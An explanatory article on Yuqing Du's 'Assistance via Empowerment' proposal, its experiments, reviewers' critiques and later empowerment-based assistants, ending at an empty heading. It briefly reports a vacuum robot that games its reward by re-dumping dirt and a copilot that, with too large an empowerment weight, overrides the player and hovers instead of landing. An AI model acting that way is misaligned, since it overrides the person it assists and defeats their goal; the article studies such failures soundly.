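# Yuqing Du's proposal to assist people by empowering them instead of inferring their goals

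## Why Du proposed helping people without guessing their goals

Yuqing Du is an AI researcher who works on how artificial agents can learn from people and help them. In 2020 Du, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and five co-authors proposed that a machine can assist a person without working out what the person wants. The machine acts to increase what the person is able to do, and the person decides how to use that ability. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", presented the idea at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In this technical sense, empowerment measures how much control someone's actions give them over their surroundings.

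Du came to the subject from robotics. At the University of British Columbia, Du earned a degree in engineering physics and researched human-robot interaction at the CARIS Lab. Du then did a PhD at Berkeley, advised by Pieter Abbeel. The thesis, *Human-Centric Reward Design* (Du, 2023), treats assistance as part of a wider question about where an agent's reward should come from. The thesis committee included Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both co-wrote AvE, and Stuart Russell. All three had helped invent the framework from which AvE departs. According to Du's page, Du is now a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, working on post-training (the later stages of a model's training) and multimodal generation, including the systems Nano Banana, Imagen and Veo.

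### Assistance when only the person knows the goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function scores the agent's states or actions, and so defines what it learns to do. In a video game, the score often works as the reward, but in other settings the reward function is easy to get wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

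Assistance makes the problem harder, because the right reward depends on whom the robot is helping. Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing tool, works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it alone. First, the robot could adopt the person's goal as its own, so that after watching people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if the robot were not there, which rules out teaching. Someone who stops to show a robot the backup coffee supplies makes coffee less efficiently in order to teach the robot where they are.

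Their alternative is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human can see. θ represents whatever determines the person's aims, such as a destination or the plan of a house. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. Because the robot receives the person's actual reward, it benefits from learning θ, and the person benefits from teaching θ to the robot.

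Most of the robot's work is then goal inference: estimating what a person wants from what they do, and helping with that. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build with blocks, and the robot does not know which of two Tetris shapes the person has in mind. After each human action it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

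Here $b(\theta)$ is the robot's probability that the goal is θ, and $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ is its model of the human, the probability that a person with goal θ would take action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between two shapes. Its model gives a person who wants the first shape an 80% chance of placing a block on the left, and a person who wants the second a 20% chance. One block on the left raises $b$ for the first shape to 80%, and another raises it to about 94%.

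### How inference goes wrong

Du and colleagues name two causes of failure, both visible in that formula. One is a wrong model of the human. Robots commonly treat people as "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose good actions, and the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. But people may avoid risk more than the model predicts, or misunderstand the controls. If the builder in the illustration always starts on the left out of habit, the robot still ends up 94% sure, even though the two blocks carry no information about the shape.

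The other cause is a list of candidate goals that leaves out the true one. Bayes' rule cannot repair this, because a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero, and all the probability is divided among false goals. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, including Dragan, studied a person who pushes a robot away because she wants it to keep its distance. If none of the robot's candidate goals involves distance from the person, it treats the push as evidence about something else and changes its behaviour in ways she did not intend. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help, since the robot compares the candidate goals only with one another. Their remedy still relies on inference, but the robot estimates how relevant each correction is to anything it can represent and learns less from those that fit badly.

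A longer list of goals is less likely to omit the right one, but it also gives the robot more to rule out before it can act with any confidence. In 2020 this looked like a serious problem, and assistance games had mostly been limited to small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, have since shown that a large number of goals need not by itself prevent useful help. They trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated builder placed or broke about 200 blocks when working alone, but needed only 158 such actions with the assistant and completed more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient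 learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

This weakens Du's argument that there are too many possible goals more than it weakens the argument that the right goal may be missing from the robot's candidates. Houses share much of their structure, and some help, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan. The designers also knew in advance that every goal would be an arrangement of blocks, and they modelled the builder carefully. Outside a game, goals may change while the robot is still learning them, or behaviour may not be enough to identify them, which is why *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also avoids relying on people's actual goals.

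### Clearing the hallway or carrying the person

AvE also argues that even a perfect estimate of a person's goal would not settle who should do what. Suppose a person wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. One robot might move the objects aside so the person can walk, while another might carry the person to the far end. Both robots would have understood the goal and achieved it. Du and colleagues accept that either kind of help may suit the circumstances, and they say the line between assisting people and solving their tasks for them is unclear.

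A reward that depends only on arrival gives both robots the same score. In principle, an assistance game could distinguish them by including the wish to walk in θ along with the destination. But the robot would then have more to infer, and people's behaviour may reveal less about how they want to be helped than about where they want to go. Du and colleagues wanted an objective that favours clearing the path without the robot having to learn each person's preference.

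### Empowerment as a measure of control

The quantity they chose comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. A communication channel takes in a signal and puts out another, perhaps garbled. Its capacity is the most information that the output can carry about the input. Empowerment treats the world as such a channel, with a person's actions as the input and the later state of the world as the output:

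$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I[\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s]$$

The state $s$ is the current situation, $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, and $S_T$ is the state after the last of them. The designer chooses $T$, the number of steps ahead to consider. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the final state from knowing the actions. The distribution $p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action sequence, and the maximum is the largest $I$ that any such distribution produces. This distribution is used only for the calculation and needn't match how anyone behaves, because empowerment measures what a person could bring about, not what they will do.

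Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$I[\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s] = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s)$$

The term $H(S_T \mid s)$ is large when many different final states are possible. The term $H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, and subtracting it removes the variation due to chance. For example, if a lift takes its passenger to one of four floors at random, whichever button the passenger presses, both terms equal two bits and the passenger's empowerment is zero. Without noise, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach.

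AvE gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal mistakenly picks B. A robot that considers the person's empowerment opens both B and C, but has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The paper gives no numbers for this example, and two of its reviewers found the figure hard to follow. The arithmetic is simple if staying put counts as one outcome and nothing happens by chance. The values below are illustrative.

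| Doors open | Distinct outcomes for the person | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (stay) | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| B | 2 (stay, B) | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| B and C | 3 (stay, B, C) | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| A, B, C and D | 3 (stay, B, C) | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |

The robot doesn't need to know that the person wants C, because opening any new door is worthwhile if it gives the person somewhere new to go. But opening C alone is worth one bit, the same as opening B alone, so a robot that ignores goals and has time to open only one door would have no basis for choosing the one the person wants.

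### An older idea in a new setting

Empowerment began as a motive for an agent acting on its own behalf. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a utility function that would suit any creature or robot without being redesigned for each task. They saw that high status gives chimpanzees more options, as money does for humans and a wide choice of moves does for Othello players. They summed up the principle as keeping one's options open. In their simplest test, an agent moves around an empty grid. It can reach five cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits for one step and 3.7 bits for two. A fixed box nearby lowers empowerment by blocking paths, while a box the agent can push raises it if the agent can perceive the box, because the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own.

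To use empowerment for assistance, one agent must choose its actions according to another agent's empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied this idea to computer games in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). Their companion character maximises a weighted sum in which the player's empowerment has the largest weight, and it has no explicit model of the player's goals. A dead player can affect nothing, so when an enemy is about to shoot the player, the player's empowerment is highest if the companion stands where it can shoot the enemy or take the bullet.

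Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the idea to robots, crediting its core to a 2014 paper by Salge and others. They proposed using human empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. A robot would calculate how its position affects what the person can do, without needing to understand the word "harm". In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and drops when the robot gets so close that it obstructs the person.

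Polani co-authored AvE as well as the 2005 and 2017 papers it builds on, and two reviewers questioned its novelty. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *AvE* (2020), Reviewer 2 called the novelty "somewhat questionable", and Reviewer 4 wrote that Salge and Polani's paper "essentially proposes the same idea". Reviewer 4 also objected to the draft's claim that earlier empowerment methods did not apply directly where the human has a particular goal, since Salge and Polani had written that one can combine empowerment with rewards for a specific task. The final version of AvE drops the claim. It instead describes earlier work as discussing the idea conceptually, and AvE as turning it into a method for assistance and evaluating it with real users.

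The principle that a robot should act to raise a human's empowerment had already been published. AvE added a direct comparison with goal inference, a faster substitute for calculating empowerment, which is usually too slow to compute, and what Du and colleagues believed to be the first successful use of the concept to assist real people. Reviewer 3 thought neither ingredient was new but considered the combination a good contribution that could lead to many others. After Du and colleagues replied to the reviews, all the reviewers agreed that the paper should be accepted, though NeurIPS's meta-review described the test domains as simplistic.

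Du and colleagues recommended inference when the set of possible goals is small and includes the true one. In their experiments, inference got people to their goals in fewer steps under those conditions. They expected empowerment to help when the set is large or omits the true goal, and proposed hybrids of the two methods for later work. A hybrid would need some way to detect which situation it is in. The size of the set is easy to check, but a robot that only compares the goals in the set has no direct sign that the true one is missing.

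## How AvE trains an assistant, and what its experiments found

AvE trains an assistant by reinforcement learning and adds the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. Du and colleagues write the combined reward as

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers what the assistant should do whatever the person's goal is, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment. The designer sets the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$, which determines how much $R_{\text{original}}$ the assistant will give up for a gain in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$. When $c_{\text{emp}}$ is zero, the assistant is an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximizes only $R_{\text{original}}$.

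The formula doesn't model how the person chooses actions. Both the assistant and the person act, and the assistant learns from the combined result, treating the person as part of the environment. The method does require knowing which actions the person can take, since empowerment depends on them.

### A faster substitute for empowerment

The standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm calculates true empowerment in small worlds with known rules, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With six possible actions, there are about 60 million ten-step sequences. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) wrote that the amount of computation required had limited empowerment to small sets of discrete states, and proposed a faster approximation. Du and colleagues considered the methods available in 2020 still too slow, because they wanted the assistant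 to learn while a person played a game, which meant estimating empowerment again at every state.

Their shortcut adapts one from Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, who simulated a sample of action sequences instead of all of them. On a grid, one can then count the distinct final states. In a continuous world counting is useless, because two simulated runs almost never end in exactly the same place. AvE measures how spread out the end states are instead:

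1. Start a simulation from the current state.
2. Pick an action at random, update the simulated state, and repeat for $T$ steps.
3. Record the final state, go back to the start, and do the same again until there are $N$ runs.
4. Put the numbers that describe all the final states into one list, and use the variance of that list in place of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$.

Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many the person can choose between, so the two can rank situations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a person on a line can reach only the positions listed below, the random runs reach each of them equally often, and nothing else happens by chance.

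| Positions within reach | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| −5, 5 | 25 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |

An assistant using the proxy would steer the person towards the first situation, which has two distant options, and away from the second, which has five nearby ones.

The choice of state variables also matters, and Reviewer 1 asked for details of its effect. Step 4 pools all the coordinates into one list, so if ten runs end at the same point, 0 metres across and 10 metres up, the list contains ten zeros and ten tens. Its variance is 25, although the runs did not spread out.

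Another problem is that the proxy counts variation due to chance, which true empowerment leaves out. Reviewer 4 imagined a robotic wheelchair that uses the proxy to "empower" its occupant at a busy street. On a pedestrian crossing, nearly every attempt ends on the far side, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so the proxy gives jaywalking the higher score. The reviewer also pointed out that the method of Salge and colleagues seemed to apply only to deterministic worlds, a limit the draft of AvE did not mention.

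In the final version, Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes "homogeneous noise and high SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), meaning that chance must affect outcomes about equally everywhere, and much less than the person's actions do. The NeurIPS meta-review listed this among the paper's "clear limitations". Du and colleagues also added two checks. The first used a swinging pendulum, for which researchers already knew how empowerment varies from state to state. Like empowerment, the proxy is highest when the pendulum is upright and low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. The second repeated their gridworld experiment with the proxy. Neither check resembles the street in the jaywalking objection, so that objection still limits where anyone should use the proxy.

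### A person boxed in by blocks

The gridworld experiment compared empowerment directly with goal inference. A simulated person heads straight for a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for the person to move are in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move any block to an adjacent free cell. The grid is simple enough for the assistant to estimate empowerment without the variance proxy. It samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

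Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps. In the case below, the person starts in the centre of the grid with blocks on all four sides. The oracle is an assistant that knows the goal.

| Assistant | Success | Mean steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
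| Inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 |

With a short and correct list, inference is as reliable as empowerment and gets the person to the goal in nearly half the steps. Inference fails about half the time when the list omits the goal or includes every cell. The average of 2.27 steps in the third row leaves out the half of the trials that failed, so it doesn't show that a long list makes help quicker.

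When the person starts in a corner behind two blocks, the differences are much smaller. Inference succeeds in 100%, 92% and 90% of trials under the same three conditions, compared with 100% for empowerment and 99% for the proxy. The assistant occasionally blocks the goal because of errors in the proxy.

Goal inference fails for the same reason. An assistant that is wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes puts a block on it. The person walks up to the block and waits in the next cell. According to Du and colleagues, the person can then give the assistant no more information about the goal, and the two stay stuck until time runs out. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move the block, because the block is next to the person and reduces the number of cells the person can reach.

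This deadlock depends a lot on how the simulated person behaves. A real person might point, walk away and come back, or complain. Even standing still is informative under Bayes' rule, because someone who could walk to any other cell but waits beside a block probably wants what is under it. When every cell is a candidate, an assistant with that model of waiting could work out where the goal is and clear the block. The 50% success rate is therefore as much evidence about this particular version of inference as about long lists of goals. Reviewer 4 complained that the paper did not explain exactly how the baseline updated its beliefs.

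The 55% result is harder to dismiss because the true goal isn't on the list. But a long wait that none of the listed goals explains would at least suggest that the list is wrong. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that point would free the person, so the deadlock is a natural point for a hybrid method to switch.

The grid also suits empowerment well, because nothing in it is dangerous and a person who can reach more cells is more likely to be able to reach the right one. Reviewer 3 asked whether environments with hazards or obstacles would be harder, and later researchers tried AvE on harder tasks.

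### Sharing the controls of a lunar lander

Du and colleagues ran their experiment with real people in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player has six possible inputs, which combine a main engine (on or off) with side thrusters (left, right or off). The flags appear in a new place each time, and an attempt fails if the craft crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time. The player flies the craft together with an assistant, or copilot, which can override the player's input. Researchers call this arrangement shared autonomy.

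Reddy, Dragan and Levine had developed the underlying method in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their copilot learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, given the state of the craft and the player's input. It rules out actions whose estimated reward is too far below the best, then carries out the remaining action closest to the player's input. A reasonable input therefore goes through unchanged.

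AvE's copilot works in the same way but also stores the player's last 20 inputs. It receives a reward for landing between the flags, although it isn't given their location. The empowerment bonus at each state is the variance of the craft's final positions across ten random simulated runs from that state. Du and colleagues compared copilots trained with and without the bonus.

Du and colleagues began with the kinds of simulated pilot that Reddy and colleagues had designed. The "noop" pilot does nothing. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action 85% of the time, the noisy pilot takes a wrong action 30% of the time, and the sensor pilot steers left or right towards the flags but never fires the main engine. For comparison, an unimpaired pilot that can see the goal lands 58.2% of the time. Du and colleagues tried values of $c_{\text{emp}}$ from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001.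 The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind.

| | Noop | Laggy | Noisy | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Copilot without the bonus | 5.9 | 38.4 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Copilot with the bonus | 9.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 10.8 |

The bonus made little difference to the laggy pilot but helped the noisy pilot a lot. The noisy pilot did worse with the ordinary copilot than alone, whereas Reddy and colleagues had found that an ordinary copilot raised a noisy pilot's landing rate from 15% to 24%. The two teams trained their copilots for different lengths of time and with different settings, but the contrast suggests that AvE's ordinary copilot performed worse than the method can, which may account for part of the bonus's apparent advantage.

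Twenty people then took part in the user study. Each practised for 25 episodes and played 50 more with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Because people could improve as they played, Du and colleagues balanced the order of the copilots across participants. People landed successfully in 17% of episodes with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the one that had the bonus (p < 0.0001).

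Each copilot had trained for 500 episodes with the laggy pilot before playing with a person. Reviewer 2 doubted that another 50 episodes taught it anything, and suggested comparing the copilots before and after they played with people. Without that comparison, the study is stronger evidence that the bonus produces a helpful copilot than that the copilot adapts to its user.

### Easier landings, but not clearly more control

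After playing, the participants rated each copilot on seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Testing seven statements makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, so Du and colleagues also report p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by seven.

| Statement, in brief | With bonus | Without | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
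| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful inputs | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It gave too little assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

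Only the statement about parts of the task being easier showed a significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold after correction. The average rating for control rose by more than a point, but with 20 people this could be chance. On two further questions that compared the copilots directly, the most common answer was the strongest preference for the copilot with the bonus. The average was only 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2, so opinions differed widely.

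The result for control matters because AvE aims to increase control. Participants' comments suggest why the gain was uncertain. The copilot with the bonus kept the craft slower and steadier, but gave people less control over the left and right thrusters. Most participants could use this to their advantage, since a slow craft is easier to guide to the flags. The copilot without the bonus helped less consistently and sometimes swung the craft away from where the player was steering. Empowerment measures influence over where the craft ends up, and an assistant can increase that influence while taking over some of the controls.

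### Hovering and the reward for landing

Reviewer 4 asked whether the bonus would encourage the copilot to prevent landings. Random actions scatter the craft widely in mid-air, but near the landing site more of the simulated runs end in the same place, so the variance falls. Du reports in the thesis that this kind of failure occurs. A larger $c_{\text{emp}}$ makes the copilot focus on stabilising the craft, and if the coefficient is too large, the copilot overrides the player and just hovers.

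A more accurate measure of empowerment would still discourage landing, because a craft on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air. Anyone whose goal is to settle somewhere or commit to one option has to give up empowerment to reach it. In Lunar Lander, the reward for landing and the small coefficient on empowerment keep the copilot from preventing the player's landing.

That reward complicates the claim that AvE helps without inferring goals. The copilot earns it only by landing between flags it cannot see, and the player's inputs are its best evidence of where they are. If the player keeps steering left, the flags are probably on the left. Reviewer 4 described the result as "a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance". Du and colleagues themselves write that reinforcement learning in this setting implicitly tries to infer the goal, although they consider that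 very difficult. The copilot has no explicit list of candidate goals, so it avoids omitting the true one. But training it requires a signal of whether the person succeeded. A game provides that signal automatically, but a robot in someone's home would need another source.

Both copilots in the user study received the landing reward, which already encourages a copilot to infer the player's goal. The rise from 17% to 33% therefore measures what the empowerment bonus adds to that reward, not how well empowerment works alone.

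### Comparisons missing from the user study

The user study also did not include a copilot that explicitly inferred the goal. Such a copilot might have done well, because the possible goals in Lunar Lander differ only in the horizontal position of the landing site. Reddy and colleagues had tested Bayesian goal inference in this game with their laggy pilot. When given the possible goals and a roughly correct model of the pilot, it outperformed a copilot that worked directly from the pilot's inputs. AvE directly outperformed explicit inference only in the gridworld, with a simulated person who stops and waits.

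The study also gives no landing rate for participants flying alone, so it cannot show how much either copilot helped them. The simulated pilots' unaided rates cannot fill this gap, because one of those pilots did worse with a copilot than without. Reddy and colleagues included solo play when they tested their copilot with 12 people, and all 12 landed significantly more often with it. However, they had strengthened the lander's legs because people found the standard game too hard, so their landing rates may not be comparable with those from other studies.

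Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, tested a copilot that had no reward for reaching the flags. It made the smallest corrections it could to the player's inputs while keeping a general score above a threshold. The score penalised crashing and leaving the screen, and favoured slow, upright flight. Sixteen people played with this copilot and with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. They landed 90% of the time on average with the real copilot, and each did significantly better than with the placebo. Without retraining, the copilot also helped them fly to targets floating in the air.

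The 90% is not comparable with AvE's 33%, because Schaff and Walter gave people continuous control of the thrusters instead of six fixed inputs. Their result does show that goal-agnostic help is possible in this game without empowerment, if the designer knows what safe flying looks like and writes it into the reward. Du and colleagues see it as a benefit of their method that stabilisation emerged without such a rule. To find out whether the variance bonus does more than encourage steady flight, they would have needed to compare their copilot with one rewarded only for flying slowly and upright.

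## What later researchers repaired, extended and disputed

AvE scored a situation by simulating random actions, but people rarely act at random. Four years later, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced that score with effective empowerment, which is based on what a person does. Dragan co-wrote both papers. Most later work on the idea either uses effective empowerment or disputes it.

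### Measuring the control people use

Ordinary empowerment depends on everything a person could do. Effective empowerment considers only the person's own behaviour:

$$I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's current action and $s^+$ is a later state. The number of steps between them is random, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead $s^+$ tends to be. The assistant maximises a discounted sum of this quantity over time, so it may give the person less control now if that leads to more later.

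Suppose a person faces two open doors that lead to different rooms. Their empowerment is one bit however they behave, but their effective empowerment is one bit only if they use each door half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits if they choose one door 90% of the time, and to zero if they always choose the same one. An assistant therefore gains nothing by opening doors that nobody uses. But a person who always heads straight for the same goal also scores zero, so the measure only works if behaviour varies, for instance because the person's goals change from one episode to the next.

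To estimate it, Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A matching pair is a moment in an episode and a state that really followed it. A mismatched pair combines that moment with a state from somewhere else. One network, φ, turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers. A second, φ′, does the same without the person's action, and a third, ψ, encodes the later state. Training makes the product of the lists large for matching pairs. Apart from a constant, the difference between the two products is then

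$$(\phi - \phi')^\top \psi \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

where $a^R$ is the assistant's action. If a finished dish follows 40% of the time when the person picks up a plate, but only 10% of the time on average from the same state, the ratio is four and the assistant earns two bits.

The method needs no simulator, unlike AvE. In principle, it also repairs the flaw behind the jaywalking example, because it doesn't count variation due to chance as control. But the assistant must be able to observe the person's actions and must learn by trial and error while the person is there.

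### A floor under the average reward

Myers and colleagues also proved what they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising a person's reward. For a long enough horizon (γ close to 1),

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is the discounted sum of effective empowerment, $J$ is the reward the person earns on average over all the goals they might have, and β measures how reliably they choose good actions. A given amount of effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. Raising a minimum need not raise the reward itself, and a good average can hide a poor result for the one goal a person really has.

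The proof assumes that every state can be reached from the start, which is fairly mild, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so that no state is more likely to matter than any other. In a kitchen, the second assumption would mean that a person is as likely to want soup on the floor as soup in a bowl. Real goals are concentrated on a small part of what could happen, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

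### Better than AvE in a simulated kitchen

The experiments used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant worked from images. The table gives the scores in three kitchen layouts. The reward-inference column gives the scores with an assistant that estimates the cook's reward function and helps to maximise it.

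| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

In all three layouts, AvE scored below an assistant that moves at random. The gap was very large in Cramped Room but within the margin of error in Coordination Ring. Random play is a stronger baseline than it sounds, perhaps because an assistant that keeps moving seldom blocks a narrow passage for long. Reward inference did slightly better than random play in Asymmetric Advantages, about the same in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room.

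Myers and colleagues also returned to AvE's own gridworld. With two blocks, AvE did as well as the new method and learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did worse than a random assistant. These results make it hard to defend the variance proxy outside small worlds. They are weaker evidence about assisting people, because Myers and colleagues did not test the methods with real people, who they acknowledge may behave differently from their simulated cook.

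### Finishing the predictable part of a program

Much of the same team then moved to a setting where people already work with assistants every day. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to complete code as a programmer types. They wanted to avoid a familiar annoyance, in which the assistant suggests a large block, the programmer accepts it, and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong guess. Their method, Empower, teaches the assistant where to stop:

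1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each following token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the code so far.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, for as long as the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch of code after the cut, and then stop.

The threshold is $2^{-\eta}$, where the designer chooses η. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, and the fourth has a probability of 0.2 because the programmer could take the code in several directions. The product is 0.81 after three tokens and 0.16 after four. With the η of 0.32 used in the simulated experiments, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant would stop after the third token and leave the fourth to the programmer.

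In the main simulation, Gemma, a Google language model, played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, Empower's success rate was more than double that of the best alternative. On average, Empower raised success by 192% over an assistant fine-tuned without the stopping rule. But Gemma had also written the 4,138 programs in the training data, so the assistant had in effect been trained on its user's habits. Empower also beat the baseline on success rate when a larger Llama model played the programmer, which lessens this concern.

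Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Each worked on one Python problem for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
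| Suggestions per person, about | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, which made 38% fewer suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants also rated Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The deletion figures are hard to interpret because shorter suggestions leave less to delete. The rival assistant had no training, unlike some in the simulations, so the study can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of training on thousands of competition programs.

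People's preference for an assistant doesn't show that it gave them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. In Ellis and colleagues' study, if anything, people preferred the assistant that left more of the work to them. At the reported rates, they accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower, which they preferred, and 21 from its rival, whose suggestions were longer, so they wrote more of the program themselves with Empower.

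### How much of AvE is left in Empower

Ellis and colleagues derive their rule from effective empowerment, considering only the next token the programmer types. The information this token carries about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the token. So when the next token is predictable, the programmer has little influence by typing it, and the assistant may as well type it instead.

A choice that is hard to predict may still matter little. A programmer may pick an unusual variable name, which changes almost nothing, but the rule would treat it as a decision worth stopping for. The rule also doesn't estimate what the programmer can do after a suggestion, whereas AvE based its assistant's reward on such an estimate. The rule does keep the division of work in AvE's hallway example, where the assistant clears away the routine work and the person makes the choices. The plain-language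 summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, published with the paper at ICML 2026, describes a similar division, with the assistant doing the easy tasks and the person the interesting work.

But the study with real people set η to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. In the example above, the assistant would have continued past the fourth token and made the choice for the programmer. Ellis and colleagues picked this value of η because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

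Empower also depends on goal inference more than its origins suggest. Ellis and colleagues withheld the problem statement from the model that judged predictability, but a language model still has to pick up what a program is for to predict what someone will type next. They describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the person's reward. Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, lists their paper under *Assistance games, assistive agents*.

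### More options than a person wants

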